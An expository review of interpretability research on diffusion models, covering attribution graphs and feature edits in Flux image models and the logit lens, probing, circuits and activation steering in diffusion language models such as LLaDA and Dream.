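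Conditioning on the timestep made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, however, the error at layer 6 doubled without it, and the transcoder at layer 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error.

At three blocks, the transcoders matched or slightly beat SAEs of the same design in balancing accuracy against sparsity. When Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLP layers with transcoders at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition and style but changed in fine detail. The transcoders left 4% to 30% of the variance unexplained in the image stream and about 1% or less in the text stream. Most of the text stream's training examples were padding tokens, which may partly explain its low errors.

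### Making Flux linear for one prompt

A DifFRACT graph explains one feature at one block, stream, position and denoising step. It breaks down the feature's preactivation h*, the value before ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The method runs Flux once on the prompt, stores the intermediate values, and builds a local replacement model with three changes:

- Each normalisation layer keeps the divisor from the stored run.
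- Each attention layer keeps its attention weights from the stored run, so it only moves and mixes value vectors.
- Each MLP layer becomes its transcoder plus a stored error term, which is the difference between the real output and the transcoder's prediction.

AdaLN's scales, shifts and gates are already constant at a fixed timestep. The replacement model gives the same output as Flux for this prompt, apart from rounding errors. As long as the same features stay active, it is also linear, so the preactivation is an exact sum of contributions:

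h* − b = Σ A_feature + Σ A_error + Σ A_input

Here b collects constants such as biases, and the inputs are the prompt's embeddings and the noisy image patches. A source feature with strength z and decoder vector f_dec contributes

A_feature = z · (g ⊙ gate)ᵀ · f_dec

where g is the gradient of h* with respect to the residual stream just after the source's block, and the gate is AdaLN's multiplier for the MLP output. Suppose z is 3, f_dec is (0.6, 0.8), the gate is (0.5, 1), and g is (2, −0.5). Multiplying g by the gate gives (1, −0.5), whose dot product with f_dec is 0.2, so the feature contributes 0.6. A negative contribution would mean that the source holds the target down.

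*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes graphs for other transformers that also multiply a source's activation by a fixed linear weight. In Flux, the gradient also passes between the text and image streams through joint attention, so a graph can connect a feature on the word "red" to a feature on a red patch.

### Growing and pruning the graph

One backward pass finds every source that feeds the target, but each source has sources of its own. Tracing them all would take too long, so DifFRACT stops after 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. It decides which feature v to trace next with the score

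σ(v) = Σ_u |A_{v→u}| · reach(u)

where u runs over the features already traced, and reach(u) measures how strongly u influences the target. A feature that contributes 4 to a feature with a reach of 0.1 scores 0.4. Another that contributes 1 to a feature with a reach of 0.6 scores 0.6, so DifFRACT traces it first. The method combines the untraced features into separate error terms, which keeps their contributions in the total.

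The resulting graph for an image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature appears separately at every position. DifFRACT merges these copies, which reduces the graph to about 900 nodes but can hide contributions that partly cancel. For example, a source that contributes +5 at one patch and −4 at another appears as +1. The method then keeps the strongest features that together account for 80% of the influence in each stream, and the strongest edges that together account for 98% of the remaining influence.

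The median pruned graph for an image feature still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges. The researchers therefore inspected 50 to 100 nodes per graph and grouped features that responded to the same words. They built about 150 graphs and searched them for testable hypotheses. They selected the case studies from this search, so the case studies do not indicate how often a graph is useful.

### From text to image

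Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features at each of Flux Schnell's four steps to see how circuits change during generation. They measured the share of total absolute attribution that came from sources in the text stream. They repeated the analysis on Flux dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at similar noise levels.

| Noise level | Flux Schnell | Flux dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
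| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

The 89.9% text share includes connections between text features, so it does not measure how much of the image feature's direct input comes from text. Connections between the text and image streams made up 14.9% of edges at Schnell's first step and 2.0% at its last. The image share is expected to be low at the start because the image is still noise.

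Flux dev closely reproduced the shift, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed it only partially. At the lowest noise level, the prompt's embeddings still accounted for 17.2% of the attribution in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with about 1% in the Flux models.

The researchers also tested the shift causally by multiplying the strengths of the text-stream cat features by −30, using 12 prompts and three random seeds. This removed the cat from 72.2% of images when applied during the first two steps, but from none when applied during the last two. Tinaz and colleagues found that layout edits in Stable Diffusion's U-Net also had to be made early.

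### A white stop sign

Flux usually draws a red stop sign when asked for "a white stop sign on the road". Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature at layer 10 that responds to red regions. In that feature's graph, text features associated with red objects were active on "stop sign" and increased the red feature's activation, while features for "white" decreased it. The positive contributions outweighed the negative ones.

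The researchers tried to correct the colour by multiplying features by −80. On this prompt and two similar ones, suppressing the red feature alone worked for a minority of the 30 seeds. Suppressing it together with three text features from its graph worked for 26 to 30. The comparison is biased towards the graph because the second edit changes four features instead of one.

A fairer test always changed four features, the red feature and three text features, with each method choosing the text features differently. It used eight prompts and 30 seeds, for 240 images per method, and the annotator did not know which method had produced each image. The co-activation method chose text features that tended to be active with the red feature across 48 prompts.

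| How the three text features were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

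The graph and co-activation did not differ statistically significantly in colour. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects, but when a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer significant.

Most of the graph's failures came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", where it destroyed the object with all 30 seeds. The other 210 images had about three failures. The researchers suggest that a strawberry is recognisable partly by its colour, so suppressing its association with red also removes the strawberry.

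The graph had a clearer advantage on the other models. A vision-language model judged these images, and the comparison covers only cases where the unedited object was red.

| Model | Requested colour, graph | Requested colour, co-activation | Object destroyed, graph | Object destroyed, co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| Flux dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
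| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

The graph-based edit fixed the colour more often on all three models, but it still destroyed a third of the objects on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

### Turning a dog into a cat

The graph for a cat feature in the image stream contained a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had negative connections to cat features. Mazur and colleagues suspected that this text feature keeps cats out of dog pictures. They tested this by multiplying feature strengths by negative numbers, using 12 dog prompts and three seeds.

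| Intervention on dog prompts | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppressor × −60 | No cats in 36 images |
| Dog features × −60 | Dog removed in 29 of 36 images, cat in 1 |
| Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | Cat in 13 of 36 images |

Neither edit alone switched the animal. Combining them did, even with smaller multipliers, so the success was not due to greater strength. The comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect, though, because the multipliers also changed.

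The result is good evidence that the suppressor can influence whether a cat appears, but weaker evidence that it prevents cats in normal generation, because multiplying a feature by −30 does more than switch it off. If the suppressor normally lowers a cat feature's preactivation by 0.5, the inverted version raises it by 15. Setting the suppressor to zero would test its normal role more directly.

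### Context, position and number

Graphs can also reveal features that shape an object without being active on its name. In the graph for "baseball bat", some text features responded to words such as "batter" and "glove". When the researchers suppressed these context features, 87.5% of images showed a bat-shaped object that people no longer recognised as a baseball bat. Suppressing the features for the bat itself had this effect in 27.1% of images. When a vision-language model judged the images instead of people, the 87.5% figure fell to 37.5%, because the model still classified many of the objects as bats.

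For prompts with a red object on the left, multiplying the "left" features by −10 and the "right" features by 10 moved the object to the right half in 85% of images. Multipliers of −30 and 30 ruined 59 of 80 images, so the useful range is narrow.

Other interventions gave little control. When prompted for five objects, Flux drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "five" raised the average to 6.44, and amplifying those for "four" raised it to 5.49. Amplifying the larger number's features produced more objects, but neither average matched the number amplified.

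When Flux was prompted for rooms "without a cat", text features for emptiness were active, but amplifying them produced only 10 of 80 images with no cat, compared with 7 without intervention. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from all 80. The researchers conclude that Flux represents the negation in its text stream, but that the negation doesn't reach the image.

### How much does a graph explain?

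Mazur and colleagues checked 86 graphs from their case studies. For image features, the features in the graph accounted for 46% of the preactivation (after subtracting constants), error terms for 30%, and the input embeddings for 12%. The rest was lost to thresholds and pruning. For text features, the features in the graph accounted for 84%. The graphs are therefore much more complete in the text stream than in the image stream, where the image is formed.

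The researchers also tested the graphs' predictions against the original model, Flux, by removing influential features one at a time and ranking the resulting changes in other features. For image features, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.68 with the actual one, close to the 0.72 that other researchers had found in a related test on a language model. For text features, the correlation was 0.55. These results suggest that the connections are generally real, although individual predictions can be far off.

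In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 public language-model transcoders and found that many features closely match single MLP neurons. These features accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs and were less faithful to how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. If Flux transcoders behave the same way, some nodes in a DifFRACT graph may depend on the training run, and retraining the transcoders could produce a different circuit.

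The graphs also leave out Flux's last three double-stream blocks and its 38 single-stream blocks. Mazur and colleagues say that transcoders for the single-stream blocks would have exceeded their computing budget. An edit's effect on the picture passes through all of these blocks, so a graph can identify a feature whose edit removes the cat without showing how the rest of the network produces the new picture.

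The attention weights are fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from "stop sign" to an image patch, but not why the patch attended to those words. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) explained some attention patterns in much smaller models, which they trained to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above blue circle". When the text encoder gave each word a fixed random vector, one cross-attention head matched words such as "above" with positions in the image and marked where the first object should go. A second head supplied the object's shape. Removing the first head's attention to relation words reduced layout accuracy from 67% to 33%, and removing the second head's attention to shape words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%.

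With T5, a pretrained text encoder that Flux also uses, the model learned a different circuit. That circuit took both the relation and the object from a single token, because T5 had already mixed information between the words. This model was also nearly perfect on its training task, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added a filler word to the prompt.

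## What can be read from a diffusion language model while it denoises?

Diffusion language models output scores for words, so most tools for reading autoregressive models work on them with small changes. From a half-written text, researchers can read the model's current guess at a masked word, how much of the text is filled in, and sometimes its topic. They know less about how the models use this information. The most complete account of a mechanism comes from networks with only two or three layers.

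### The models

Most of the research uses four models.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 12 | Trained from scratch |
| SEDD | 124 million | 12 | Trained from scratch |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 32 | Trained from scratch |
| Dream | 7 billion | 28 | Converted from Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model |

Sahoo and colleagues introduced MDLM, which has the same architecture and training text as SEDD. MDLM learns to predict masked words, while SEDD learns ratios between the probabilities of different texts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training loss. LLaDA and Dream also predict masked words. Converting an autoregressive model to a diffusion model takes much less compute than training one from scratch. Researchers have also studied two other converted models, DiffuLLaMA (from Meta's LLaMA-2) and DiffuGPT-M (from OpenAI's GPT-2-medium).

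Commercial models are now much larger than this. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* (8 September 2026) describes Mercury 2.5 as the largest diffusion language model the company knows of. The model generates 1,107 tokens per second on Nvidia graphics processors, and Inception compares its quality with that of other developers' cheaper models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Customers use it through an API, which gives no access to activations. The experiments below all use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none uses Google's DiffusionGemma.

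### A logit lens over layers and steps

In an autoregressive model, the logit lens shows how a prediction changes from layer to layer. In a diffusion language model, the prediction also changes from one denoising step to the next. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, May 2026) applied the lens at every layer and denoising step. It measured agreement, the share of positions where the highest-scoring word matched the one in the finished text. The table shows the results for MDLM over 128 steps.

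| Layer | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

In MDLM and SEDD, agreement rose gradually with depth and time. In the larger models, it jumped at a late layer, around layer 22 in Dream and layer 26 in LLaDA.

Agreement rises over time partly because more positions already hold their final word, which the lens only has to recover. In MDLM, agreement at these filled positions exceeded 80% from about the middle layers on. The masked positions are more informative. Their agreement at the last layer rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last, so the model increasingly determines words before the sampler reveals them.

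The jump in the large models is harder to interpret. It could mark the layer where the model's word prediction becomes fixed, or the layer where its activations start to use the output layer's coordinates. The second explanation is a form of basis drift, which also affects the lens in autoregressive models. The earlier layers certainly contain information about the text, since a linear probe at layer 8 of Dream identified the sentiment of half-masked reviews with 95.0% accuracy, well before the layers where the lens showed much. Telling the two explanations apart requires a corrected lens, such as the tuned lens.

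The result for MDLM also depends on how much of the output layer the lens includes. MDLM normalises the final activation, then scales and shifts it by amounts that depend on the noise level. When Zhou and colleagues skipped these steps and used only the word matrix, the highest agreement fell from 87% to about 8%. They conclude that the activations are almost unreadable without the noise level. But this shorter lens also omits the normalisation and any scaling that is the same at every noise level. Sahoo and colleagues also found that MDLM worked without the noise level as an input. Giving the full output layer a wrong noise level would be a fairer test. In SEDD, the shorter lens still reached 72% agreement.

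### Does the model track its own progress?

Many image denoisers receive the timestep as an input, but LLaDA and Dream do not. In July 2026, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Clocks*, asked whether these models work it out for themselves. They defined progress as the share of the answer already filled in:

τ = 1 − (masked positions / answer length)

τ is the fraction of positions that hold words, so it is 0.25 when 16 of 64 positions are filled. At each layer, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict τ from the activation at a single position. In LLaDA-1.5, an updated LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance in τ at every layer, which shows that a single position carries information about the whole text. The results for Dream were similar. Probes trained only on masked positions did slightly better than those trained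 only on filled ones.

To test whether the models use this information, Rulli and colleagues sorted activations into 100 levels of progress and calculated the mean μ for each level and layer. They then swapped the mean for the current level t with the mean for a target level t̂:

h′ = h − μ_t + μ_t̂

For example, with a text that was 20% complete, they could subtract the mean for 20% and add the mean for 80%. Swapping in the mean for a later level at layer 29 of LLaDA made the model more confident in its predictions, and swapping in the mean for an earlier level made it less confident. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect on confidence and changed the output probabilities about half as much.

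The swap may do more than change a clock, however. The means cover masked and filled positions together, and their proportions change as the text fills up. Suppose every masked position had the activation m and every filled one had u. The mean at progress τ would then be

μ_τ = (1 − τ)·m + τ·u

These means would form a straight line even though each position recorded only whether it was filled. Moving along the line would make each masked position look more like a filled one, which alone could raise confidence. In the actual models, more than 90% of the variation between the means in a typical layer lies along one direction, roughly as this explanation predicts. The explanation can't account for the probes that worked on masked positions alone, or for the curve the means follow in two dimensions. Computing separate means for masked and filled positions would show how much of the effect comes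 from progress.

The effect also depends on the layer: swaps in early layers had little more effect than random vectors. When Rulli and colleagues made the swap at layer 6, the progress that probes read from later layers moved back towards its true value. The model appears to recalculate progress from the text, which limits the effect of early edits.

*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) provides independent evidence from small masked models trained from scratch without a timestep input. After the first attention layer, a linear probe could estimate the share of masked tokens from the activation at a single position. Changing the activation along the probe's direction changed the uncertainty of the predictions.

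### Features at masked and filled positions

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for each of six layers in Dream and six in LLaDA. One SAE was for masked positions and the other for filled positions, because the two hold different kinds of information.

The researchers had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to predict the feature's activity in other texts. For a Dream feature that responded to the "Internet of Things", the predictions were correct for 13 of 14 texts. For a feature described as responding to the letter "e", the language model predicted activity in all 14 texts, but the feature was active in only four. These are illustrative examples, so they do not show how many features are easy to interpret.

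Some features are active before the words they relate to appear. Zhou and colleagues compared the strength of topic features at masked and filled positions in MDLM. Early in generation, masked positions accounted for 55% to 80% of the combined average strength. Sentiment features at the shallowest layer they studied showed the opposite pattern and mostly followed words that had already been filled in.

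#### Why can an SAE lower the loss?

Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations in early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA with reconstructions from very sparse SAEs lowered the loss on masked words. Replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes a language model worse because the reconstruction loses information, and this is what they found in the autoregressive models Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.

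They do not explain this result. One possible explanation is that early activations contain variation that does not help predict the missing words, and an SAE limited to a few features discards much of it. The effect generally shrank as the SAE used more features, which fits this idea. An autoregressive model has no masks in its input, so it may have less of this variation to discard. A direct test would insert the SAE only at masked positions, then only at filled ones, and compare the losses.

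Whatever the cause, the lower loss does not make the SAE more faithful. A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a large drop means the SAE has changed the computation it is meant to describe.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs trained on the base version of Dream work on the version trained to follow instructions. They worked almost as well as newly trained SAEs at five of the six layers, but not at the deepest.

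#### Features and decoding order

A masked model can fill positions in any order, and the order strongly affects the result. Wang and colleagues had Dream answer 800 maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, filling one position per step. It solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order, and 59% when it filled the positions where its predictions were least uncertain first. Ranking positions by the gap between the two most likely words gave 56%.

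At each position, the researchers compared the most active features at consecutive steps. They calculated similarity by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. If the features are {a, b, c, d} at one step and {a, b, c, e} at the next, the similarity is 3/5.

When the model filled positions in random order, the features changed little from step to step. In the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed a lot early on and then settled. Deep-layer features kept changing even after a position had received its word, which can't happen with causal attention.

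Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help researchers design better decoding orders. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three orders, two of which are similar. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a random order produces worse text and the features may simply reflect that text.

### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

None of these tools shows which words of the prompt the model relied on. In October 2026, Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapted integrated gradients, an established attribution method, to do this for any layer and denoising step. Their method runs the model twice on the same half-written answer, once with the prompt visible and once with it masked. If a and a′ are the activations at the chosen layer in these two runs, and F scores how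 strongly the model favours its answer, the attribution is

(a − a′) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a (a′ + α(a − a′)) dα

The method averages the gradient of F along a straight line from a′ to a and multiplies the average by the distance moved. For example, if a is a single number that moves from a′ = 1 to a = 3, and F = a², the average gradient is 4 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 8. This equals the change in F from 1 to 9. In the full model, the attributions of all positions also add up to the prompt's total effect on the score. But how the method divides that total among the positions depends on the straight line, which passes through activations that the model may never produce.

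The researchers used the method to test guesses about DiffuGPT-M, which they had fine-tuned to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and which answered "Yes" too often. The attribution centred just above layer 7 of 24 for both "Yes" and "No" answers, which counted against the guess that the two relied on the prompt at different depths. The answers did differ in confidence, with the model strongly favouring "Yes" from the first step but starting only slightly above 50% for "No".

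On questions that required a chain of facts, support for the right answer concentrated on the facts in the chain more than chance would predict. When the model answered wrongly, support concentrated on the facts it cited. But when the cited chain differed from the correct one, Aswal and Hudelot could not tell the two apart by their attributions. The method therefore can't yet show whether a model reasoned the way its answer describes.

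### A circuit that copies in both directions

Catruna and Radoi identified the parts of a network that carry out induction, in which a model finds another occurrence of the current context and copies the token that appeared there. Induction is a basic way of learning from examples in a prompt, and its circuit is one of the best understood in autoregressive models.

Autoregressive and masked diffusion models were trained with the same architecture, which had one to three attention layers and no MLPs. Each test text was a sequence of 256 random tokens followed by a copy of it, so a model could predict a masked token only by finding the matching token in the other half. The score was the gain in log-probability over a text without the repetition.

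One-layer models scored close to zero. The two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 when the copy came earlier in the text and 4.07 when it came later. A score of 4.13 means the repetition made the correct token about 62 times as likely.

Suppose the text contains "X A Y" in one place and "X □ Y" in another. The circuit fills the gap in two stages:

1. In the first layer, one attention head records each position's left neighbour and another records its right neighbour. Both the gap and the A are now marked with X and Y.
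2. In the second layer, several heads attend from the gap to the position with matching neighbours and copy the A.

Removing heads one at a time supports this account. In three two-layer models with scores of 3.5 to 3.9, removing the left-neighbour head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5, and removing the right-neighbour head by 1.6 to 2.1. The researchers also wrote texts in which the left neighbour pointed to one answer and the right neighbour to another. The models gave the two answers similar probabilities, and removing either head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the remaining head.

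The diffusion models were better at induction only because they had more context. With only the neighbours on the left visible, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23 and the autoregressive model scored 3.46. With neighbours visible on both sides, the diffusion model scored 4.39. It is unknown whether LLaDA or Dream contains the same circuit.

### What happens to old circuits after conversion?

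A diffusion language model converted from an autoregressive one starts with circuits learned for left-to-right generation. Kong, Lee and Jo compared two converted models with their originals in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (January 2026). They scored the connections between attention heads and MLPs by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1,000 for each task.

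A model can solve two of the tasks from the text on the left. In indirect object identification, it works out which of two people received something, and in the other task it names a year later than a given one. Two more tasks depend on the whole text. Countdown asks for a calculation that reaches a target number, and infilling asks for a missing phrase.

The table shows the average layer of each circuit, weighted by importance, and the overlap between the circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit).

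| Task | Models | Overlap | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
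| Infilling | Qwen2.5 → Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA-2 → DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means that about 324 of the 1,000 connections are the same, while 0.008 means about 16 are. Removing the shared connections for the indirect object task reduced accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing an equal number of unshared ones left it at 92.4%.

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old circuits for left-to-right tasks and moves the computation into early layers for other tasks. The shift in depth supports this conclusion better than the circuit overlap does, because Dream kept more of Qwen's circuit for infilling than for identifying indirect objects, and DiffuLLaMA kept little of LLaMA-2's circuit for any task. But some of the shift could come from extra denoising steps, since the models used one step for the left-to-right tasks and several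 for the others.

### Do the tools work only because of inherited structure?

The tools also work on models trained from scratch, so their transfer does not depend on models such as Dream still being autoregressive underneath. The logit lens gives sensible results on MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA. In all three, SAEs find features related to topic and sentiment that researchers can use for steering. LLaDA tracks its progress much as Dream does, and researchers found the induction circuit in models that never had autoregressive training.

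Conversion may still affect the tools' results. Dream keeps the autoregressive convention that the output at one position scores the word at the next, so a lens has to allow for the offset. Its features also emerge unusually late. Zhou and colleagues divided generation into eight equal parts and measured when features for topic, sentiment and style became stronger. In Dream, all growth came in the last two parts, for every attribute and layer. In MDLM, 71% of the growth in topic features at the deepest layer studied came in the first part. LLaDA was in between, with 72% of the growth in sentiment features in the first part but only 27% to 35% for topic and style.

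They think the likely cause is that Dream started as an autoregressive model. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one converted model, which also differs from the others in its training data and number of steps. DiffuGPT-M was also converted from an autoregressive model, yet it was confident in its "Yes" answers from the first step, though it had been fine-tuned on that one question. Dream is also active early on, since Wang and colleagues found that its features changed most in the early steps when it filled high-confidence positions first. Wang's measure covered the most active features of any kind, while Zhou's covered 20 features for each attribute.

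Zhou and colleagues also argue that a model's training loss shapes its features more than its architecture does. They matched each of 50 features in one model to the most similar of 50 features in another. The average similarity was about 0.08 between MDLM and SEDD, which have the same architecture but different losses. It was higher between MDLM and two models that have the same loss but different architectures, at 0.23 for Dream and 0.15 for LLaDA.

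These figures are not comparable because they come from different methods. For MDLM and SEDD, the researchers compared feature directions in activation space. For the other pairs, whose activations differ in size, they compared the words that each feature promotes. Two separately trained networks can store the same concept along different directions. If one uses (1, 0) for positive sentiment and the other uses (0, 1), the similarity is 0 even if both features promote the same words. A similarity of 0.08 is also the average for the best of 50 random directions in MDLM's 768 dimensions. MDLM and SEDD share a vocabulary, so comparing the words that their features promote would show whether the two models learned similar features.

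The comparisons between MDLM and the two large models do use the same measure, and they are weak evidence against the sceptic's view. MDLM's features matched those of the converted Dream at least as well as those of LLaDA, so Dream's autoregressive start does not seem to have made its features unlike those of a model trained from scratch.

Diffusion language models trained from scratch don't inherit weights from autoregressive models, but they still use similar architectures. LLaDA's architecture is based on LLaMA's, and MDLM and SEDD use GPT-2's. All of them have a residual stream and an output layer that scores words. These shared parts explain the tools' success better than autoregressive training does, and the image results are consistent with this. Adding vectors to Flux's residual stream works, but a logit lens can't be used on Flux because it doesn't produce word scores.

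## Can diffusion language models be steered, and at which steps?

Activation steering can change the topic, sentiment and style of a diffusion language model's text, and in the best cases a classifier detects the target attribute almost every time. Strong steering also makes the text less fluent, and how much less depends partly on which denoising steps are steered. The best steps vary by attribute and by model. In tests on four models, a simple mean-difference vector gave about as much control as more complex SAE features on two of them, with more fluent text when both were applied equally at every step.

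### Positions, steps and strengths

In an autoregressive model, researchers mainly choose a layer and a strength. A diffusion language model adds two more choices, the positions to steer and the steps at which to do it. The edit at position i and step t is

h′_{i,t} = h_{i,t} + α_t · m_i · v

where v is the steering vector, α_t is the strength at that step, and m_i is 1 for positions to steer and 0 for the rest. For the half-written text "He visited □ □", steering every position means m = (1, 1, 1, 1), and steering only the masked ones means m = (0, 0, 1, 1).

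An edit at a masked position directly affects which word is chosen there, while an edit at a filled position can only influence other positions through attention, because the sampler has already fixed the word. The effect of steering builds up through the text, since a cheerful word chosen at one step becomes part of the input to the next. The vectors themselves don't accumulate, because each step recomputes the activations from the text. Edits at late steps can influence fewer words. If a model fills 64 positions over 16 steps, four at a time, only 16 are still masked after step 12.

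### Is steering more effective than in autoregressive models?

Wang and colleagues steered Dream and LLaDA with single SAE features and compared them with the autoregressive models Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3. The models continued neutral openings such as "Once upon a time" for 30 tokens. The diffusion models used 30 denoising steps, with the same steering strength at each. The researchers steered all positions in Dream but only the masked ones in LLaDA, so the results don't show which choice is better.

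Their score combines control and fluency:

S = C + 0.3 · P, where P = (p_before − p_after)/p_before

C measures how much more strongly the text expresses the feature's concept after steering, and p is perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. If steering raises perplexity from 20 to 28, P is −0.4, which lowers the score by 0.12. The table compares Qwen2.5 with Dream, using the SAEs trained on Dream's masked positions.

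| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen2.5 | Concept gain, Dream | Score, Qwen2.5 | Score, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Steering at layers up to 14 added no more of the concept to Dream's text than to Qwen's. Dream scored higher at the first three layers only because its perplexity rose less.

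Wang and colleagues report that steering scores in deep layers are typically 2 to 10 times as high in diffusion models as in autoregressive ones. That ratio depends heavily on the perplexity penalty. At layer 23, LLaDA's concept gain with the SAE for filled positions was 1.5 times LLaMA's (0.25 against 0.17), but its score was five times as high (0.20 against 0.04) because the penalty pushed LLaMA's score close to zero. The penalty's weight of 0.3 is also a free choice. Dream's score at the same layer was 1.6 times Qwen's, but the ratio would be 1.25 with no penalty and about 6 with a weight of 0.6. At layer 27, Qwen's score is negative, so the ratio is meaningless. At each model's best layer in the table, Dream's score is about twice Qwen's.

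The comparison also used the same range of strengths for both kinds of model, although only the diffusion models receive the vector repeatedly at the same position. Perplexity can be misleading too. With the SAE for filled positions, steering at Dream's layer 27 lowered perplexity by 18%, which could mean the text was better or just more repetitive. Zhou and colleagues found that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, which lowered its perplexity.

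### When do topic and sentiment form?

The features related to an attribute grow mostly during part of the generation process, but steering with a constant strength treats all steps alike. Zhou and colleagues identified such features by comparing sports with business news, positive with negative film reviews, and formal with informal writing, then tracked them as the models generated text. In MDLM, which used 1,024 steps, topic features reached half their total growth at step 22 (2% of the way through) and sentiment features at step 232 (23%).

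The researchers turned these profiles into an adaptive schedule. If f_b is the share of a feature set's growth that falls in part b of eight equal parts of generation, the strength in that part is

α_t = α · f_b / max f

The schedule applies the full steering strength α in the part of generation with the most growth. For topic in MDLM, that is the first of the eight parts, which has 71% of the growth. If the other seven shared the rest equally, each would get about 6% of the full strength. In Dream, whose features emerge late, the schedule applies no steering during the first three quarters of generation.

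The edit itself is close to an ordinary steering vector. For each of the 20 features most specific to the attribute, the method takes the difference δ_j in average strength between the two kinds of text, multiplies it by the feature's decoder direction d_j, and adds the sum to the activation:

x′ = x + α_t · Σ_j δ_j · d_j

It leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE can't reconstruct. The SAE's role is therefore to select which directions go into the vector.

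### Effect divided by cost

Zhou and colleagues justify concentrating the strength with a small optimisation problem. Let s_t be the effect on the attribute per unit of strength at step t. The cost is the amount by which steering changes the model's word probabilities, and for small edits it grows with the square of the strength. The best schedule reaches a required total effect E at the lowest total cost:

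minimise ½ Σ c_t · α_t², subject to Σ s_t · α_t ≥ E

A little extra strength at step t adds s_t to the effect and c_t · α_t to the cost, so one more unit of effect there costs c_t · α_t / s_t. If this price differs between steps, moving strength from the expensive step to the cheap one saves cost. At the optimum the price is the same everywhere, which gives

α_t = λ · s_t / c_t

with λ chosen to reach E.

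Suppose two steps have effects of 4 and 2 per unit of steering strength, penalty weights of 1 and 2, and a required total effect of 18. A uniform strength of 3 reaches it, since 4 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 18, with a penalty of ½ × (1 × 3² + 2 × 3²) = 13.5. At that strength, the penalty per additional unit of effect is 0.75 at the first step and 3 at the second. The ratios of effect to penalty weight are 4 and 1. Using these ratios as the strengths also gives 4 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 18, but the penalty is only ½ × (1 × 4² + 2 × 1²) = 9. The reduction grows as the ratio varies more between steps, and disappears if the ratio is constant.

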